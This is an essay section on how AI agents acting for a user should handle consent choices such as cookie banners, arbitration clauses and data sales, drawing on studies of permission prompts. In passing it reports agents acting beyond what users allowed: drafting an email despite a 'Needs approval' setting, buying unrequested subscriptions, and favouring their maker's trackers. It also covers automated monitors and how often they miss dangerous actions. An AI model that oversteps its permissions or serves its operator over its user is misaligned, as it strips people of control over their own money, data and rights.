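- *Finish the task.* The agent accepts whatever the errand requires.
- *Ask every time.* The agent stops at each choice that has legal effect.
- *Follow a profile.* The agent decides from the user's known preferences and asks when it is unsure.
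- *Never choose for the user.* The agent passes on preferences the user has stated and adds none of its own.
- *Protect first.* The agent freely uses rights that protect the user, but asks before giving one up.

### Finishing the task

Someone who delegates an errand wants it done, and most people would accept cookies themselves. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) gave American volunteers a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with the researchers' own and carried out whatever the person chose. On a neutral banner, where accepting and refusing were equally easy, 61% accepted everything during a week of ordinary browsing. An agent that accepted cookies would have made the choice most of these people made and saved them about seven seconds per banner.

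It would also have given that answer for the other 39%, without showing them the question. The experiment covered only cookies, and mistakenly accepting an arbitration clause or a subscription can do far more harm. The agents that bought a newspaper subscription to enter a prize draw were following this default. In the EU, an acceptance based on a guess is not valid consent.

### Asking every time

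If Ana answers every request herself, her answer counts whether the law treats the agent as her tool, bases the result on what she authorized, or requires her personal consent. No other default works under all three approaches. But people who have to answer every request stop reading the questions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue. In *Options, Not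 Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, 13 of 16 people who use AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

However, Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference between the choices of volunteers shown a cookie banner at most every ten minutes and those shown one at most every hour. Perhaps the volunteers' habits were already fixed before the study began. Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for consent to every decision an agent makes would fail as cookie banners did.

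How an agent asks for permission also matters. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People seem to think harder about one question that covers a whole job than about many small ones.

Current products rarely offer that middle course. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had set that permission to "Needs approval".

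### Following a profile

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the agent first asks the user to briefly assess how much they know and care about privacy, then handles routine consent requests accordingly. It might accept analytics cookies on news sites for an unconcerned user and reject all third-party tracking for a strict one. It reads the site's privacy policy, cites the passages it relied on, and passes the decision to the user when the policy is unclear or the risk is high. If even the minimum consent looks dangerous, it suggests another site.

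Freiberger calls the agent "a decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy", because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and it is unclear how far a profile can meet that condition. The profile is also a privacy risk, since it can reveal a person's values and worries. Freiberger would store it on the user's device and keep only general patterns, not a detailed history. The proposal is a short design sketch that has not been built or tested.

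The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which used the decisions of 205 people to predict when users would let an agent share their data. Predictions were right 66.9% of the time with no history for the user, and one to four past queries improved accuracy by 10.8%. That is good for so little information, but many predictions would still be wrong, and the agent would need a way to identify its doubtful guesses.

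A profile built from past clicks may also misrepresent what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. If someone has accepted 200 cookie banners in a hurry, her agent can't conclude from this that she likes tracking.

Users could write the rules themselves, but they tend to avoid committing to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting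 and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 choices, so they still had to make those decisions themselves. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. Some approvals may have been sincere, since a person can welcome a lounge pass she didn't request. The groups were small, and Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment. Even so, a menu of preferences evidently doesn't spare users from deciding, because most will choose to be asked later.

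### Never choosing for the user

Kochar and colleagues would not let an agent express any preference on its user's behalf without her instruction. She can sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are and whether they are reversible, and let the agent act alone in some tiers. The agent must leave anything she hasn't explicitly allowed for her to decide.

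The researchers tested the idea on an agent that books a weekend trip. The agent finds flights, reserves a hotel room, buys a non-refundable ticket, and gives the airline the user's passport number and similar details. The platform adds two actions the user never requested: tracking fare changes and subscribing her to a newsletter. Under the platform's defaults, four of these six actions went ahead without her approval. With her preferences switched on, the agent asked before every action she had not allowed, and declined the action if it could not reach her.

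This default has the clearest principle behind it, because nobody can attribute to Ana a choice she didn't make. It also suits the legal system that Kochar and colleagues want, in which companies may use data only for the task she requested, so she would be protected even if she said nothing.

In the United States today, people often lose rights by staying silent. If Ana's agent says nothing about the sale of her data, the streaming service sells it, and if the agent can't reach her for 30 days, she loses the chance to refuse arbitration. An agent without instructions can safely decline a non-refundable ticket, but doing nothing isn't safe when the user faces a deadline.

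### Protecting first

The main argument for letting an agent use protective rights without asking is that it leaves the user with more choices. If the agent opts Ana out of data sales and she would have preferred to allow them, she can change the setting at any time. But she may be unable to get out of an arbitration clause that the agent accepted and she would have refused.

The law already treats exercising a right and waiving one differently. California's rules on opting out of data sales and the GDPR's rules on objecting to direct marketing require less of a person than the rules on consent do. Lawmakers seem to have considered whether it would be worse to exercise a right by mistake or to waive one by mistake, and an agent without instructions can do the same.

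The best default depends on both how often it is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. Most users in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues accepted cookies, so refusing by default would contradict them. But suppose 61% of users would accept and 39% would refuse. Refusing is still the better default if a mistaken acceptance does more than about 1.6 times (61/39) as much harm as a mistaken refusal. The ratio of harms is surely much higher for an arbitration clause or the sale of medical data, but it may not be for cookies on a news site.

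Farronato and colleagues did estimate the benefits to consumers for cookies. The best site-by-site policy showed all the options clearly and treated a closed banner as acceptance, and it slightly outperformed a default of refusal. Their estimate leaves out how one person's data affects others. They also found that a single choice in the browser was worth $3.70 more per user each week than the best design for separate banners, mainly because it saved time. That result supports asking Ana one question about tracking when she sets up her agent, whatever the agent does if she skips it.

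### Where protecting first goes wrong

Using a protective right can also cause a loss. A deletion request can permanently erase photographs, a purchase history or loyalty points. Leaving a class action preserves the right to sue but gives up a payment. If an agent must ask before waiving a right but not before using one, it can take either of these steps without asking.

Opting out can also cost money. The CCPA bars businesses from punishing people who use their privacy rights, but it lets them offer a discount in return for data if the discount reasonably reflects the data's value. A supermarket customer whose agent opts her out everywhere could lose a loyalty discount she values more than the privacy of her shopping history.

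An opt-out that the user didn't request may not count as her choice, because most states with rules on opt-out signals require the consumer's own affirmative decision. The agent can partly fix this by telling her what it did, so that she can approve or reverse it.

An agent that refused every term requiring the user to give something up could do almost nothing, because opening an account, booking a flight and joining a free trial all involve accepting terms. If the agent asks each time, people tire of the requests and approve them without reading. Some products avoid the problem by banning the activity entirely. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says its browser agent may not create accounts, so it could not start Ana's trial.

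### Sorting acts by the cost of a mistake

These objections suggest a better test than whether an act uses a right or waives one. The agent should consider whether the user can undo the act, what she would lose if it were a mistake, and how sensitive the information is. Some acts then change places:

| Act | Can the user undo it? | What a mistake could cost | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of data sales | Yes | Usually very little | Do it and tell her |
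| Opting out where it ends a discount | Perhaps, but the discount may have gone | Money | Ask |
| Deleting an account's data | No | Photographs, records, points | Ask |
| Accepting an arbitration clause that she can refuse within 30 days | Yes, until the deadline | Little, if she hears in time | Accept if the errand requires it, and tell her at once |
| Accepting an arbitration clause with no way out | No | The right to go to court | Ask |
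| Sharing health data | No, once others have copied it | Possibly a great deal | Ask, and have her answer in person |

If the agent can't reach the user, it should choose the option she can most easily reverse. Usually that means waiting. If waiting would harm her, as when a refusal period is about to end, the agent should take the step that protects her and tell her about it.

As a middle course between acting and asking, an agent can tell the user what it plans to do and proceed unless she objects. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) concerns model rules for digital assistants that let a consumer stay in control by either confirming a contract or having the chance to object to it. An objection period would suit acts of moderate importance, provided the user has enough time to respond.

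This approach depends on sorting acts correctly. Yan also built a program that used an AI model to classify 120 software tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. Under a simulated rule that banned one type of action, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped, or 11% when it sent doubtful cases to the user. Legal terms would probably be harder to classify, because the same "Continue" button can commit the user to different things on different sites.

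Products have started to move this way for other kinds of risk. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that asking only about risky actions was the only design said to combine security with few interruptions, and that no product used it. Three months later, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for most Claude Code users. The check looks for commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a test. Companies could build a similar check for consent and contract terms. When the check leads the agent to ask the user a question, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing her whether she can undo the action.

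### How businesses might respond

Refusing terms on a user's behalf works only as long as businesses put up with it. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, work through the likely moves and countermoves. Their essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology responds to two scholars, Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who argue that courts should stop enforcing most unread online terms. Pasquale and Carter assume that the courts agree, and then expect the following:

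1. Companies rewrite the terms they care about in a few clear paragraphs.
2. Most people still don't read them, because they increasingly leave reading to chatbots.
3. They hand the decision to "automated consumer agents", whose main job is to turn down objectionable terms. A short interview tells the agent what its user would accept, much as a form called Five Wishes records people's preferences for care at the end of life.
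4. Companies that want data promote agents of their own, which play down the risks of bad terms or collect data themselves. App stores could rank strict agents below lenient ones.
5. Companies offer small discounts for data. Each deal looks sensible to the customer, but the combined data is worth far more than the companies paid for it.

For the fourth step, Pasquale and Carter suggest licensing consumer agents, requiring their makers to disclose conflicts of interest or imposing duties of loyalty. Governments could also supply agents. For the fifth, they propose that customers receive at least 66% of the value of their data. They offer this figure as a starting point because companies would dispute what the data is worth.

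The essay is a set of scenarios and offers no evidence that events will follow this order. The first step also requires a change in American contract law that has not happened. The fourth doesn't, since companies with an interest in data already make consumer agents. Pasquale and Carter also propose a protection that any refusing agent needs, a law that stops businesses from cutting off existing customers who turn down new terms, modeled on the CCPA's ban on retaliation. Without such a rule, a business could later close Ana's account because her agent refused its new terms.

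### When the operating company sells advertising

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ads in Google's AI Overviews and below ChatGPT's answers for users on the Free and Go plans. Kochar and colleagues report that OpenAI also gives advertisers a script that sends data on page views and purchases on their websites to OpenAI. If a shop's cookie banner covers that script, an OpenAI agent that clicks "Accept" lets its own maker collect data about its user.

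Finishing the task is the most profitable default for such a company, and it looks like good service. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe their users loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if no harm results. Its example is a developer that profits when people spend more time with its product. Each answer may seem helpful on its own, so the conflict shows only in the pattern. Similarly, accepting one cookie banner doesn't prove a conflict, but one is evident if a company's agents refuse most trackers and accept the company's own.

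Courts have not settled whether operating companies owe this duty. The article recommends independent review of how developers train and test their systems, and says developers should give written reasons wherever they put engagement ahead of users' interests. To check consent decisions, a reviewer could compare how often the agent accepts tracking by its operating company, by that company's partners and by everyone else.

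Users can correct some biases themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve AI models and found that adding a short request to the user's question removed the bias in all of them. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. It also works only when the user is asking a question, so it can't help Ana with a cookie banner she never sees.

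### Ana's errand, act by act

Ana asked for a free trial and a cancellation, and said nothing else. The defaults would handle her errand as follows, assuming that her profile records a dislike of tracking and nothing more:

| Act | Finish the task | Ask every time | Follow a profile | Never choose for the user | Protect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | Accepts | Asks | Refuses | Leaves it, or asks if it blocks the page | Refuses |
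| Terms with an arbitration clause | Accepts | Asks | Asks about the clause | Asks | Asks |
| Written refusal of arbitration | Does nothing | Asks | Asks | Asks | Sends it |
| Sale of her data | Does nothing | Asks | Objects | Asks | Objects |
| Renewal at $14.99 a month | Agrees | Asks | Asks | Asks | Unclear, since a future charge waives no right |
| Cancellation | Cancels | Asks again | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |

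Finishing the task gets Ana her trial without a single question, and leaves her with tracking, an arbitration clause and the sale of her data. Asking every time sends her six questions about a free week of television. Sorting the acts by the cost of a mistake needs only one message before the agent signs up, and a short report afterwards:

| Act | What the agent should do | What it should tell Ana | What record it should keep |
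|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | Refuse everything the site can work without | That it refused advertising cookies | The banner, the button it clicked and the time |
| Terms | Accept them if the clause allows a later refusal, otherwise ask first | That disputes go to arbitration unless she refuses within 30 days | A copy of the exact terms, with their date and version |
| Written refusal of arbitration | Send it soon after sign-up unless she objects, or prepare the letter if she has to sign it | That it sent the refusal, or that the letter needs her signature by a given date | The notice, the address and proof of delivery |
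| Sale of her data | Object, and ask whether to do the same on every site | That it objected, and how to reverse this | The objection, any reply and her answer about other sites |
| Renewal | Ask before signing up, because it commits her money | The price, the date of the first charge and the plan to cancel | The offer as the page showed it, and her answer |
| Cancellation | Cancel on the first day if she can keep watching, otherwise well before the deadline | That the service confirmed it, or at once if the site blocks the agent | Every attempt, with its time, and the confirmation |

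Only the renewal price justifies interrupting Ana, but the agent can mention the arbitration clause and the sale of her data in the same message. If she doesn't reply, the agent should wait, because she loses nothing by starting a free trial a day later. Once it has signed up, it should cancel without waiting for her, since she has already told it to cancel.

The record of the terms matters most in a later dispute. The acceptance system described in *Anumati* could show which version a user had accepted, and when, throughout the life of an account. A company would normally build such a system to protect itself, but a copy of the records would be just as useful to Ana, for instance if the service changed its arbitration clause and claimed that she had agreed to the new one.

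Keeping these records conflicts with some of the privacy proposals. Kochar and colleagues would let an agent keep a log of its work only as long as the task requires, unless the user chooses otherwise, and Freiberger would discard detailed histories. Ana's trial lasts a week, but a dispute over it could arise years later. The agent can keep the evidence she would need, such as the terms, the notices and the confirmations, on her own device or in her email. It can delete the rest, including the pages it visited and what she watched, once the service has confirmed the cancellation.
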